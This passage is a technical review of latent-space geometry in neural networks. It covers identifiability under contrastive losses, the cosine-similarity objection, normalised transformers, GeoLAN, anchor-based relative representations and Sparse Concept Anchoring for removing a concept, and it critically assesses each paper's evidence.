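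The possible states of many systems do not fill a sphere. The disc's positions, for example, fill a square. For such regions, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the inner product in the loss with a distance and recover the factors up to an affine map, which can shift, rotate and stretch them. They recover each factor separately, apart from order, sign and scale, if the distance depends on the choice of coordinate axes, as the sum of absolute differences does. On the sphere, the factors are recovered only up to a rotation, so single coordinates have no fixed meaning and only the angles can be interpreted.

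Work since 2021 has extended this kind of result to other losses. *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues that minimising cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, makes a representation a linear transformation of the factors. The theorem covers training on class labels and self-supervised training in which each photograph is its own class and the network must recognise altered versions of it. The alterations determine which factors the representation keeps. For example, random crops move the disc around in the frame, so training on them treats the disc's position as noise, and no later reading of the angles could recover it.

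A linear transformation may not preserve angles, because it can stretch some directions more than others. Ghosh and colleagues describe their map as linear in the text but write it as orthogonal in the formula, and only an orthogonal map is guaranteed to preserve angles. Nelson and colleagues' 2026 result on correspondence needs no pairs, but it assumes that the process of turning states into data nearly preserves distances.

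Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues also cast some doubt on the assumption that the factors are evenly spread. They trained an image network on photographs with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, and found that the variance along successive principal directions fell off as a power law. If the factors covered a sphere evenly and the network only rotated them, the variance would be the same in every direction. They attribute the power law to the structure of the factors themselves. This evidence is indirect, because Barlow Twins uses a different loss from the one in the theorem, but I don't expect the factors of natural photographs to be evenly spread.

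### The objection to cosine similarity

Steck and colleagues' objection applies to models that learn from inner products and whose users then read cosines. Their recommendation models give every user and every item a vector, and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of the two. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every item by some number and divide the second coordinate of every user by the same number:

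| Second coordinate of the items | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predicted interest | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| divided by 3 | (1, 1/3) | (1, −1/3) | (2, 3) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| multiplied by 3 | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

The predictions are identical, but the two items are unrelated in one version, similar in another and nearly opposite in the last.

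The regulariser determines whether this freedom remains after training. Steck and colleagues compare two common ones. The first penalises the product of the user and item matrices, which rescaling does not change, so the cosines stay arbitrary. The second penalises the squared lengths of the user and item vectors separately. These squared lengths add up to 9, 15.2 and 24.1 in the three rows, so the penalty differs between them, and the solution is unique up to a rotation. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are a good measure of similarity. They also cite experiments in which the first regulariser gave better predictions on new data, so a designer who selects models by accuracy alone may well end up with meaningless angles.

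Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems because different layers often have different regularisers. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared cosines in BERT, a deep language model, with human judgements of word similarity. They found that the cosines understated the similarity of words that were frequent in the training data, even after controlling for words with several meanings. They suspect that frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the space.

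The same example shows why normalising during training, as Bouhsine recommends, removes the freedom to rescale. If the recommendation model predicts interest from the cosine between user and item, its predictions for item 1 in the three rows become 0.95, 0.79 and 0.47. The rows now fit the data differently, so training can favour one of them. But normalising does not rule out the twisted globe, because twisting keeps every vector at length one. To rule it out, we still need assumptions like those of Zimmermann and colleagues.

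The normalisation also has to apply to the layer being interpreted. Contrastive networks usually normalise only their final output, so the guarantee does not cover angles in earlier layers.

### A transformer that stays on the sphere

Loshchilov and colleagues extended the constraint to a whole language model in *nGPT* (2024). A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called its hidden state. Every layer updates this vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. In an ordinary transformer, each update is added to the hidden state, which can grow to any length.

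The normalised transformer, nGPT, scales the hidden states, the token embeddings and the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length one. Each block proposes a new point on the sphere, and the hidden state moves part of the way towards it before the model scales it back to length one:

h ← normalise( h + α (h_block − h) ).

The step sizes α, which the paper calls eigen learning rates, are learned separately for each coordinate. Suppose h = (1, 0), the block outputs (0, 1) and α is 0.2 for both coordinates. The update gives (0.8, 0.2), which normalises to about (0.97, 0.24), so the hidden state has turned about 14 of the 90 degrees towards the block's output. A token starts at its own embedding and, after two such steps per layer, ends at a point that should predict the embedding of the next token.

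Placing representations on a sphere makes angles comparable throughout the network, because no layer can encode information in vector length. But the loss does not tie particular angles to particular states. *nGPT* reports matching an ordinary transformer's accuracy in 4 to 20 times fewer training steps. The maze-solving network of Zela and colleagues builds on this design.

*Training nGPT* (2026) extends the constraint beyond the original architecture with a training recipe for larger hybrid models. These models combine transformer layers with Mamba-2 layers, which process sequences differently, and activate only some of their parts for each token. The recipe directly controls the angle by which each update turns the parameters.

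### GeoLAN: discouraging crowded directions

In ordinary language models, hidden states often lie in a narrow cone, so most angles between tokens are small and a few directions account for most of the differences. In *GeoLAN*, Pan and Woodard (2026) tried to correct this by adding two regularisers during further training of existing models.

The regulariser for hidden states scales the token vectors in a layer to length one and projects them onto a random direction u. In d dimensions, evenly spread unit vectors have a variance of 1/d along every direction, so the penalty is the average over u of

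(variance along u − 1/d)².

The method estimates this with 64 random directions per batch. The other regulariser acts on the attention matrices, which record how much each token draws on every other token. It penalises matrices with very unequal singular values, a sign that a few patterns dominate.

The hidden-state penalty depends only on variances, so it does not always make the vectors fill the sphere uniformly, although Pan and Woodard say it does. For example, four tight clusters at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle have a variance of exactly 1/2 in every direction, so the penalty is zero. Wang and Isola's measure would detect the gaps between the clusters.

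The hidden-state penalty is also tiny compared with a language model's ordinary loss, which is typically above 1. As defined, the penalty cannot exceed about 2/d², or 0.000002 for vectors of 1,000 numbers, and Pan and Woodard multiply it by 0.001. A single attention head of dimension 128 that has collapsed onto one pattern adds about 0.24 after weighting. Unless the code rescales the hidden-state penalty, any real effect of GeoLAN probably comes from the attention term.

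They trained three sizes of Google's Gemma-3 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3 on web text, with four seeds for each setting. They compared GeoLAN with an unregularised baseline and a control that used weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. The table gives averages over the seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Final-layer variance in the ten strongest directions, control → GeoLAN | MMLU accuracy, control → GeoLAN |
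|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.5% → 85.3% | 24.6% → 25.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.7% → 88.2% | 59.2% → 60.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.7% → 32.4% | 62.4% → 62.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 97.8% → 97.6% | 72.9% → 72.1% |

Pan and Woodard conclude that the mid-sized models benefited most. Their explanation is that the smallest model has to pack several concepts into shared directions, so spreading its vectors does harm, while the largest model already has a complex geometry that a simple penalty disturbs. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The best geometric results came from the only Llama model, whose vectors were far less crowded to begin with, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of model family.

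The changes are also tiny. The paper emphasises Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread between runs, so it can be large even when the difference is small if the runs are nearly alike. For Llama, averaged over all layers, the share of variance in the ten strongest directions was 0.7 percentage points lower than in the control (d = −1.33, p = 0.218) and 0.6 points lower than in the baseline (p = 0.027). The main text reports the d from the control comparison alongside the p-value from the baseline comparison. Pan and Woodard report 60 such comparisons, and chance alone would put about three of them below p = 0.05.

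GeoLAN barely changed the measures of interpretability. PCA probe efficiency, which is meant to capture how compactly the principal directions hold meaningful information, rose from 503.8 to 504.2 in Llama, an increase of less than 0.1%. In Gemma-3-12B, the rate at which the model preferred stereotyped sentences fell from 67.4% in the baseline to 66.8% (p = 0.0065), but the difference from the control was not significant. GeoLAN also slowed training by 15 to 20%.

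The accompanying theorem adds little support. It states that sufficiently uncrowded vectors divide the latent space into nearly orthogonal regions called grains, each with a readable meaning. But the proof defines the grains as separate connected regions, so their overlap is zero by definition, and the paper calls the resulting bound trivial. Separate regions need not be orthogonal, since two of them can lie in the same direction from the origin. The argument for readable meanings assumes near-orthogonality instead of deriving it.

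In Llama, the principal directions matched slightly less well across seeds with GeoLAN than with the control (average similarity 0.622 versus 0.630). Pan and Woodard suggest that the axes can rotate more freely between runs when the variance is spread more evenly. Four seeds are too few to confirm such a small difference, but the reasoning is sound, because principal directions are well defined only where the variances differ. Such a rotation would not change the angles between hidden states.

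## Choosing anchors and describing states relative to them

If retraining a network only rotates its latent space, every coordinate changes but the angles between vectors stay the same. We can then describe a state by its angles to a few chosen vectors and ignore the coordinates. Moschella and colleagues call such a description a relative representation. They choose k inputs a₁, …, a_k as anchors, encode them with the same encoder e as everything else, and replace the latent vector of each input x with a list of cosines:

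r(x) = ( cos(e(x), e(a₁)), cos(e(x), e(a₂)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)) ).

The list always has k numbers, however many coordinates the latent space has, and computing it requires no training.

### What changes the list

Suppose the latent space is a plane with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a state lies at (0.866, 0.5), 30° from the first anchor and 60° from the second. Its list of cosine similarities to the anchors is (cos 30°, cos 60°), which is also (0.866, 0.5). The table gives this list after each of several changes to the whole plane, including the anchors.

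| Change | State | Anchors | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.866, 0.5) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.866, 0.5) |
| rotate by 40 degrees | (0.342, 0.940) | (0.766, 0.643) and (−0.643, 0.766) | (0.866, 0.5) |
| double the first axis | (1.732, 0.5) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.961, 0.277) |
| add (1, 0) to every vector | (1.866, 0.5) | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (0.966, 0.866) |

The rotation changes every coordinate but does not change the list. Reflections don't change the list either. Neither does multiplying the vectors by positive numbers, even a different one for each vector, so the list omits anything the network encodes in a vector's length.

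Doubling the first axis makes the state appear 16 degrees from the first anchor instead of 30, and the shift makes it appear 15 degrees away. A decoder can undo either change, so lists from two models are comparable only if the models differ by nothing more than rotations, reflections and scale. Moschella and colleagues assume this, and point out that common normalisation layers centre the latent space, which removes shifts. Centring does not correct stretched axes, however.

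### How many anchors fix a direction

States at +30 and −30 degrees both have a cosine of 0.866 with the first anchor, so that anchor alone can't distinguish them. The second anchor can, because their cosines with it are 0.5 and −0.5.

In general, scale the anchors to length one and stack them as the rows of a matrix A. If u is the direction of a latent vector with d coordinates, its list is

r = A u,

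which is a set of k linear equations with d unknowns. If d of the anchors are linearly independent, only one direction satisfies the equations, and we can recover it as u = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀr. With d − 1 independent anchors, the solutions form a line, which meets the sphere of unit vectors in at most two points. These are mirror images, like the states at +30 and −30 degrees. In three dimensions, a second anchor generally narrows the circle of possible directions to a pair, and a third leaves one.

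Independence is a weak requirement, because two anchors 5 degrees apart are independent but nearly redundant. In the plane, an error of 0.01 in the second cosine moves the recovered second coordinate by 0.01 if the anchors are perpendicular, but by 0.01/sin 5°, or about 0.11, if they are 5 degrees apart. Although d anchors are enough in principle, extra ones can reduce such errors. With a frozen image encoder, Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. When they trained the encoder and the classifier together through the list, adding anchors sometimes made training unstable or collapsed the latent space.

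Although each number in a list is a true cosine, the angle between two lists is generally not the angle between the states. The inner product of two lists is uᵀAᵀAv, which is proportional to the original inner product uᵀv only if the anchors are spread evenly enough for AᵀA to be a multiple of the identity. For example, with anchors at 0 and 60 degrees, two perpendicular states at 0 and 90 degrees have the lists (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.866), which are only about 63 degrees apart.

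*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the original paper's two lead authors, reports how well the conversion to lists preserves geometry. Similarities between words before conversion correlated with those after it at 0.79 for one collection of word vectors and 0.78 for another.

### Examples as anchors

The simplest anchors are examples from the training data. Moschella and colleagues suggest inspecting an anchor to get a sense of what its number in the list means. But an example has many properties. If the anchor picture shows a dim disc at the left edge, a high cosine might mean that a new disc is on the left, that it is dim, or that it is fairly close in both respects. If the anchor picture also has a smudge from the lens, the cosine is even harder to interpret because it may reflect the smudge.

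To compare ways of choosing examples, Moschella and colleagues used FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different texts. They converted about 20,000 shared words to lists of similarities to the chosen examples, then found each word's ten nearest neighbours in both sets. The score is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct words across the two groups.

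| How they chose the anchors | FastText to Word2Vec | Word2Vec to FastText |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| farthest point: keep adding the word farthest from those already chosen | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| k-means: take the word nearest to the centre of each cluster | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| the 1,000 most frequent words, after skipping the first 400 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

A score of 0.34 corresponds to roughly five shared neighbours out of ten. Comparing the original vectors directly gave a score of zero. Moschella and colleagues expected anchors that cover the space well to do best. Frequent words did do worst, but the other three methods were nearly tied. A few hundred random words probably cover the space well enough.

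These scores measure agreement between models but not whether a person could understand the anchors. Farthest-point selection covers the space by picking unusual examples, whose meaning is hardest to judge. K-means favours crowded regions, so its anchors are more typical but may miss rare states. In the most redundant case, every anchor is the same example, so each state is described by a list of identical numbers.

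For classification, Moschella and colleagues recommend taking anchors from every class. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the classes, so the reading is built using labels even if training never used them.

### Anchors from elsewhere, and learned centres

An anchor can also come from data the model was never meant to handle, provided the encoder represents it properly. To compare how models of different languages represent product reviews, Moschella and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and their translations as anchors. They call such matched items parallel anchors. Two models that accept the same inputs can share anchors without any matching, but for models of different languages someone has to supply the translations, which are outside information about which inputs correspond.

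Anchors from another domain may work well as coordinates but poorly as explanations. A person learns very little about a toaster review from its cosine similarity of 0.3 with a sentence about a railway. Such anchors may also cover the wrong directions, if the differences that matter among reviews hardly occur in the encyclopedia that supplied the anchors.

A learned anchor, such as the centre of a cluster, averages out differences between individual examples. If the model has a decoder, one can decode the centre and inspect it, as Faremi and colleagues did with their scalp maps. But an average can fall where there are no data. The latent vectors of the rotating arrow form a ring, so their average is close to the origin, where direction means almost nothing. Separate training runs also number their clusters differently, so the seventh centre in one model need not match the seventh in another.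 The k-means anchors in the table avoid this numbering problem because they are actual words, which one can look up in both models.

### Archetypes

Archetypes are extreme examples, or blends of a few, chosen so that every other state is approximately a weighted mixture of them:

e(x) ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k,

where a₁ to a_k now stand for the latent vectors of the archetypes. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, a post-hoc method, use a similar constraint to keep their dictionary directions close to the data.

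If the latent space of the disc pictures is a true square, its four corners can serve as archetypes. A disc in the middle of the top edge is half "top left" and half "top right", and this description is easier to read than a list of cosines.

The weights differ from the cosines. With archetypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the vector (0.7, 0.3), whose cosines with the archetypes are 0.92 and 0.39. Stretching an axis or shifting the space can change the cosines but leaves the weights unchanged, provided the mixture is exact and both models use the same inputs as archetypes. For example, doubling the first axis turns the vector into (1.4, 0.3), which is still 0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1). A shift preserves the weights because they add up to 1.

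However, a point's archetype weights may not be unique. For example, the centre of the square is an equal mixture of the top left and bottom right corners, but also of the other two corners, or of all four. Guaranteeing unique weights requires at most three archetypes in a plane, and at most d + 1 in d dimensions. But a triangle whose corners lie in the square can't cover the whole square, so with only three archetypes, some points in the square would not be mixtures of them.

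A ring of arrow directions has no corners, because every direction is equally extreme. An equal mixture of two opposite arrows lies in the empty middle of the ring. A hypersphere has a milder form of this problem, since a mixture of two different unit vectors always has length less than 1 and so lies inside the surface.

A search for extremes is also likely to find damaged or mislabelled examples first. If one is used as an archetype, every other state is described partly in terms of a state that doesn't really exist. Looking at each archetype before using it is an easy precaution.

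### Joining separately trained models

The strongest evidence that lists are stable comes from swapping parts between models. Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders whose decoders receive the list instead of the latent vector, using 500 anchors, 500 latent coordinates and five seeds. They connected the encoder from one run to the decoder from another without further training, a procedure they call zero-shot stitching. The table gives the average reconstruction error over four image collections, multiplied by 1,000.

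| Model | Decoder input | Encoder from the same run | Encoder from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoencoder | latent vector | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| autoencoder | list of cosines | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| VAE | latent vector | 2.84 | 91.27 |
| VAE | list of cosines | 5.22 | 14.97 |

The original paper described the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude. Maiorca gives a lower range of 5 to 35 times, depending on the model and the data, and the individual results support that range. But even without swapping the encoder, the average error was nearly twice as high with lists as with latent vectors. Swapping the encoder roughly tripled the error with lists.

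The researchers trained a classifier on English Amazon reviews to predict whether the rating was good or bad, then tested it without retraining on reviews in other languages. A separate language model encoded each language. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Language of the reviews | Latent vectors | Lists, with translated reviews as anchors | Lists, with Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
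|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Stitching was less reliable between image encoders with different architectures. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one classifier scored 82 with the encoder it was trained on and between 53 and 62 with three others. Using latent vectors directly, it scored below 1 with the only other encoder whose vectors had the right number of coordinates.

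One encoder, RexNet, had more latent coordinates than there were anchors, so its lists could not determine every direction. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted here into 20 classes, the score of the classifier trained on RexNet fell from 80 to between 53 and 60 when the researchers swapped its encoder, while classifiers trained on the other encoders never scored below 75. This fits the count of equations above, but the number of anchors can't be the only cause, because on ImageNet the largest fall came when another model's classifier received vectors from RexNet.

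A model's accuracy also correlates with how similar its lists are to those of a good reference model. Moschella and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 models trained to classify the nodes of Cora, a network of scientific papers. Over the course of training, similarity and accuracy had an average correlation of 0.955, excluding models that never reached a validation accuracy of 0.5. Labels are still needed to establish that the reference model is good, though not to compare the lists.

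All this is evidence that the structure is stable, but it does not show that the structure means anything to a person. The review classifier learned from star ratings how to use 768 cosines to Wikipedia sentences, and nobody could read a reviewer's opinion directly from those cosines. Stitching would work exactly as well if every anchor had a false description, since neither the encoder nor the classifier uses the descriptions.

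Even agreement between lists is easy to overestimate. Two vision transformers, compared on CIFAR-10 photographs with 500 anchors, gave lists for the same photograph with an average cosine of 0.97. For the word vectors, the average was 0.86. But the words did far better when the researchers used one model's lists to search for the same item in the other. They scored this search by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores that are 1 if the correct item comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on. The words scored 0.94 and 0.98, depending on which model's lists were used to search, and the photographs scored 0.27 and 0.30. The lists for all the photographs probably pointed in similar directions, so a high cosine did little to identify the right one.

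### Measuring along the data surface

Cosine is one of several measures that can fill the list. Maiorca compares them by which transformations leave them unchanged. Euclidean distances to the anchors stay the same under shifts and rotations, but not under changes of scale. Sums of absolute coordinate differences stay the same when coordinates are shifted or reordered, but not under general rotations. Stretching one axis changes all of these measures.

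Maiorca also describes a method, developed with Cannistraci and others, that computes several lists with different measures and combines them. It uses several measures because pretrained image models differed in which one best revealed their similarity. However, the combination sometimes did worse than a single measure when the models had different architectures.

Curved distortions are harder to handle because the swirl from an earlier section can change the cosine between two vectors of different lengths to almost any value. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the cosines with distances along the surface that the decoder produces. These distances are the same in all equivalent models under the conditions of Syrota and colleagues.

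To avoid optimising a separate path to every anchor, Yu and colleagues draw a straight line in the latent space from the state to the anchor, divide it into N steps, decode the points z₀ to z_N along it and add up the changes in the output:

length ≈ ‖D(z₁) − D(z₀)‖ + ‖D(z₂) − D(z₁)‖ + … + ‖D(z_N) − D(z_N₋₁)‖,

where D is the decoder. With small enough steps, the result cannot be less than the true geodesic distance, since no path is shorter than the shortest one. The cost is about N passes through the decoder for each anchor.

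Eight steps were enough for the approximation to reach a rank correlation above 0.99 with the values from optimised paths, in tests on 100 handwritten digits and 100 CIFAR-10 photographs. This supports using the approximation to rank pairs by distance, but it does not show that the lengths are accurate.

The shortcut also loses part of the guarantee, because which line is straight depends on the coordinates. Suppose one model represents points in the plane by x and y, and another represents the same points by radius and angle. Between two points at radius 1 and angles 0 and 90 degrees, the first model's straight line has length √2, or about 1.41. The second model's straight line follows the arc at radius 1, so its length is π/2, or about 1.57. Rotating, shifting or stretching the axes, including the doubling that changed the cosines, keeps straight lines straight, so the approximate lengths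 stay exactly the same. If the space is bent, the lengths agree only roughly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can fail where the latent space is strongly curved, typically far from the training data.

### What the geodesic version gained

Yu and colleagues first trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds and tried to match the encodings of 10,000 test images in one model to their encodings in the other. The geodesic lists gave nearly perfect matches with few anchors, and their results depended less on which anchors were drawn than those of the cosine lists. With five anchors, the geodesic matches were good enough to fit a linear map between the two latent spaces, and the second model's original decoder then reconstructed the images almost perfectly. The cosine lists did not achieve this with five anchors.

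Large pretrained vision models usually have no image decoder, so Yu and colleagues trained a small network, called a head, on top of each model and measured lengths in the head's output. One kind of head learned to predict class labels, and the other learned to recognise each training image as its own class, which requires no labels. The table compares both kinds of head with cosines for four pretrained models. It reports mean reciprocal rank for finding the same image and accuracy for stitched classifiers.

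| Images | Same image found: cosine, class head, image head | Classifier accuracy: cosine, class head, image head |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13, 0.05, 0.39 | 90.7%, 95.5%, 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.17, 0.11, 0.45 | 77.5%, 87.4%, 77.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.22, 0.41, 0.57 | 54.9%, 50.1%, 47.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 0.14, 0.28, 0.52 | 53.1%, 59.5%, 55.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.07, 0.03, 0.31 | 38.4%, 59.0%, 41.6% |

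In every collection, the image head was best at finding the same image. The class head was best at classification except on ImageNet, where plain cosines did better. The average accuracies include each model paired with its own classifier, which makes all three methods look better. Without those pairs, the averages for the birds fall to about 47%, 54% and 50%.

The information in a distance depends heavily on where it is measured. The class head, for example, has only ten outputs for CIFAR-10, so distances there retain little beyond the class. They work well for classification but are nearly useless for telling two photographs of cats apart. The class head was also trained on class labels, so its geometry is not label-free.

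The gain from the image head may not come from following a curved surface. Some of it could come from the extra training the head received on each collection, since the cosines came from the pretrained models unchanged. In an earlier version of the paper, Yu and colleagues also note that the head's distance, an angle on a sphere, strongly resembles the original cosine, and they call the assumption that the data lie on a unit sphere rather strong.

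Matching photographs to captions remained difficult. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the geodesic lists raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.01–0.03 to only 0.08–0.11.

### The method in 2026

With lists, a new model needs only its own encodings of the anchors to become comparable with all the others, but existing decoders expect latent vectors. Maiorca's thesis describes a method that computes the list r in one model and then solves r = A u for u, where A contains the other model's anchors. The solution u is a direction in the second model's latent space, which that model's original decoder can use. The list contains no vector lengths, so the method has to handle scale separately.

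The supply of matched anchors is still a limit. Maiorca describes a procedure that starts with a small set of matched pairs and finds more by repeatedly aligning the two spaces. On CIFAR-10, using only the starting pairs to search for matches worked far worse than using a full set of anchors.

Maiorca presents the shared geometry of separately trained models as an empirical regularity across 14 studies, without a theorem for when it holds. Nobody can tell in advance whether two models are similar enough for their lists to agree, so each new pair has to be tested on inputs that weren't used as anchors.

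## Fixing anchor positions before training, and the labels this takes

The anchors in the previous section were examples or learned centres, so their positions in the latent space depended on training. A designer may instead want to choose positions before training, for example by deciding that red will lie along the first axis. Anyone who later wants to read, weaken or delete the model's representation of red then knows where to look.

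Placing red in a chosen direction requires a loss term that ties that direction to red inputs, and computing this term requires some information about which inputs are red. With only a reconstruction error and a term that spreads the vectors out, red could end up in any direction, because the decoder can undo any rotation of the latent space.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested how little of this information is enough, using a method they call Sparse Concept Anchoring. They released their paper in 2025 and published it in a workshop's proceedings in April 2026.

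### The loss and its schedule

The autoencoder takes a colour's red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 1. The encoder outputs four numbers, the model scales them to a vector z of length one, and the decoder turns z back into a colour. The encoder and decoder each have one hidden layer of 16 units, so the network has about 260 parameters.

The loss is the reconstruction error plus some of the following terms, each with its own weight. The anchor for red is v = (1, 0, 0, 0).

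| Term | Penalty | Colours it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| separation | average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a batch of 64 | all |
| anchor | 1 − z·v | those labelled red |
| subspace | z₃² + z₄² | those labelled vibrant |
| repulsion from a direction u | max(0, z·u) | all |
| repulsion from the first axis | z₁² | all |

The exponent of 100 gives the separation term a very short range. Two vectors contribute 0.68 when they are 5 degrees apart, 0.22 at 10 degrees, and 0.002 at 20 degrees. The term therefore keeps colours from bunching closely together but hardly affects their arrangement at larger angles. Because 100 is even, the formula also penalises pairs that point in nearly opposite directions.

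The anchor term is 0 at the anchor, 0.13 at 30 degrees from it and 1 at 90 degrees. The subspace term pulls vibrant (bright and saturated) colours into the plane of the first two axes, where they form a colour wheel. The repulsion terms apply to every colour, so they need no labels.

The weights of the loss terms changed over the 1,500 training steps. In the basic model, which has no repulsion terms, the separation weight started low and fell to nearly zero in the second half. The anchor weight peaked in the middle of training, when the anchor term rotated the colour wheel until red pointed along the first axis.

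Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked, so they tuned the schedules by hand while watching the latent space develop. This tuning is also a form of supervision, because someone who can see which colour each point represents has far more information than the labels in the loss provide.

### Counting the labels

The labels are random, to imitate cheap and unreliable annotation. Each time a colour with values r, g and b comes up in training, it receives the label "red" with probability

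0.08 × [ r (1 − g/2 − b/2) ]⁸.

This is 8% for pure red, 0.8% for an orange with values (1, 0.5, 0) and 0.03% for pure yellow. The result was 83 ± 8 red labels among 96,064 training samples.

But those samples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours, so each colour appears about 188 times. Pure red receives about 15 of the 83 labels, and most of the others go to similar colours. The 0.09% is therefore a share of presentations, and it may not carry over to a collection in which each item appears only once.

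The main model also used about 108 labels for vibrant colours, which made the latent space easier to read but were not essential. In a model with only red labels, removing the component along the anchor raised the error for red by 0.23, compared with 0.28 in the main model.

### Removing red

To suppress red in a trained model, Fraser and Wielopolski subtract the part of each latent vector that lies along the anchor:

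z′ = z − (z·v) v.

If pure red lies exactly at the anchor, this leaves the zero vector, which the decoder never received in training. Its output then depends only on its biases, the constants it adds at each layer. The researchers assumed that these would produce a middle grey, for which the error would be

[ (1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² ] / 3 = 0.25.

In the model shown in the paper, red came out as dark grey, with an error of 0.284. The paper calls 0.25 a theoretical bound, but it is only the error predicted for one shade of grey. A black output would give an error of 0.33, and a cyan output would give 1.

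A more informative test is whether the damage to other colours depends on how similar they are to red. Suppression shortens a vector's component along the anchor by the cosine of its anchor angle. If the decoder is roughly linear, the output changes in proportion to that cosine, so the squared error grows with the square of the cosine. If the cosine also tracks similarity to red, the squared error should grow with the square of the similarity. Over 60 runs with different seeds, this relationship had an R² of 0.95 ± 0.02, where 1 is a perfect fit.

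This is fairly good evidence that the anchor angle can be read as a degree of redness in nearly every run. The evidence is indirect, though, because it is inferred from the decoder's errors, and the researchers built the similarity formula themselves from hue, saturation and brightness.

### How deleting an axis destroyed cyan

Suppression changes activations while the model runs, and can be switched off. To remove red permanently, the researchers set all the weights into and out of the first latent coordinate to zero. In the basic model, this raised the error for red by 0.33, as intended, but also raised the error for cyan by 0.34.

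Cyan (0, 1, 1) is the corner of the colour cube farthest from red (1, 0, 0), so it settled near (−1, 0, 0, 0), the point on the sphere directly opposite red's anchor. Almost all the information about cyan was therefore in the coordinate meant for red. Suppression did not affect cyan because the full version of the formula acts only on vectors within 90 degrees of the anchor. Deleting the coordinate removes negative values as well as positive ones, so it also removes most of the information about cyan.

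Scaling to length one then adds to the damage. Suppose the encoder's raw output for cyan is (−5, 0.1, −0.05, 0.1). Without the first coordinate it is (0, 0.1, −0.05, 0.1), which the model scales up to (0, 0.67, −0.33, 0.67). The decoded colour now depends entirely on three numbers that were previously too small to matter. If that colour is effectively random, the expected error is 1/3, which is close to the errors for both red and cyan. Lime and purple are roughly perpendicular to red, so removing the first coordinate changed them very little.

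To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski built a second model with both repulsion terms. One pushes every colour off the first axis, and the other pushes them all away from the direction opposite red. The axis repulsion is strong early in training, to clear the axis. From about step 200, the anchor term dominates and draws the labelled reds onto the axis. Deleting the axis in this model raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged to two decimal places.

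The second model also has five latent coordinates, and the extra one is probably necessary. Colours vary in three independent ways, so representing them as unit vectors takes at least four coordinates. A model with five still has four after one is deleted, but a model with four would have only three, and some different colours would have to share a latent vector.

### Selected models, a missing comparison and a toy problem

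The errors for single colours come from selected models. In each experiment, the researchers kept the runs that no other run beat on selectivity (the R² described above), reconstruction and organisation together, and displayed the most selective of these. Selection made little difference for suppression, where the selected model had an R² of 0.99 and the average was 0.95. For deletion, the selected model had an R² of 0.98, but the average over the 60 runs was 0.86 ± 0.15, so a typical run removed red much less cleanly. The deletion scores also use the cube of the similarity. The researchers observed this exponent in the results and did not derive it.

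Selecting models this way requires knowing how similar every test colour is to red, which a designer with only 83 noisy labels would not know.

A single label is also enough to put red on the first axis. One can train without labels, encode one red example, and rotate the latent space until that example lies at (1, 0, 0, 0). The decoder can undo the rotation. The paper does not compare this method with anchoring during training. A rotation would place red just as precisely, but it would not clear other examples from the rest of the axis, so the case for anchoring is stronger for the five-coordinate model than for the basic one.

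Colour is an easy domain because it has three dimensions, similarity is easy to define, and labels such as red for (1, 0, 0) are uncontroversial. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that language may need a larger share of labelled data, because its concepts are more complex, depend on context and are harder to label consistently. They also say that a transformer might route information around an anchored layer, and that anchoring many concepts at once might make training difficult. For a first attempt on text, they suggest labelling whole passages by their source or with an automatic classifier.

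### Fixed anchors without names

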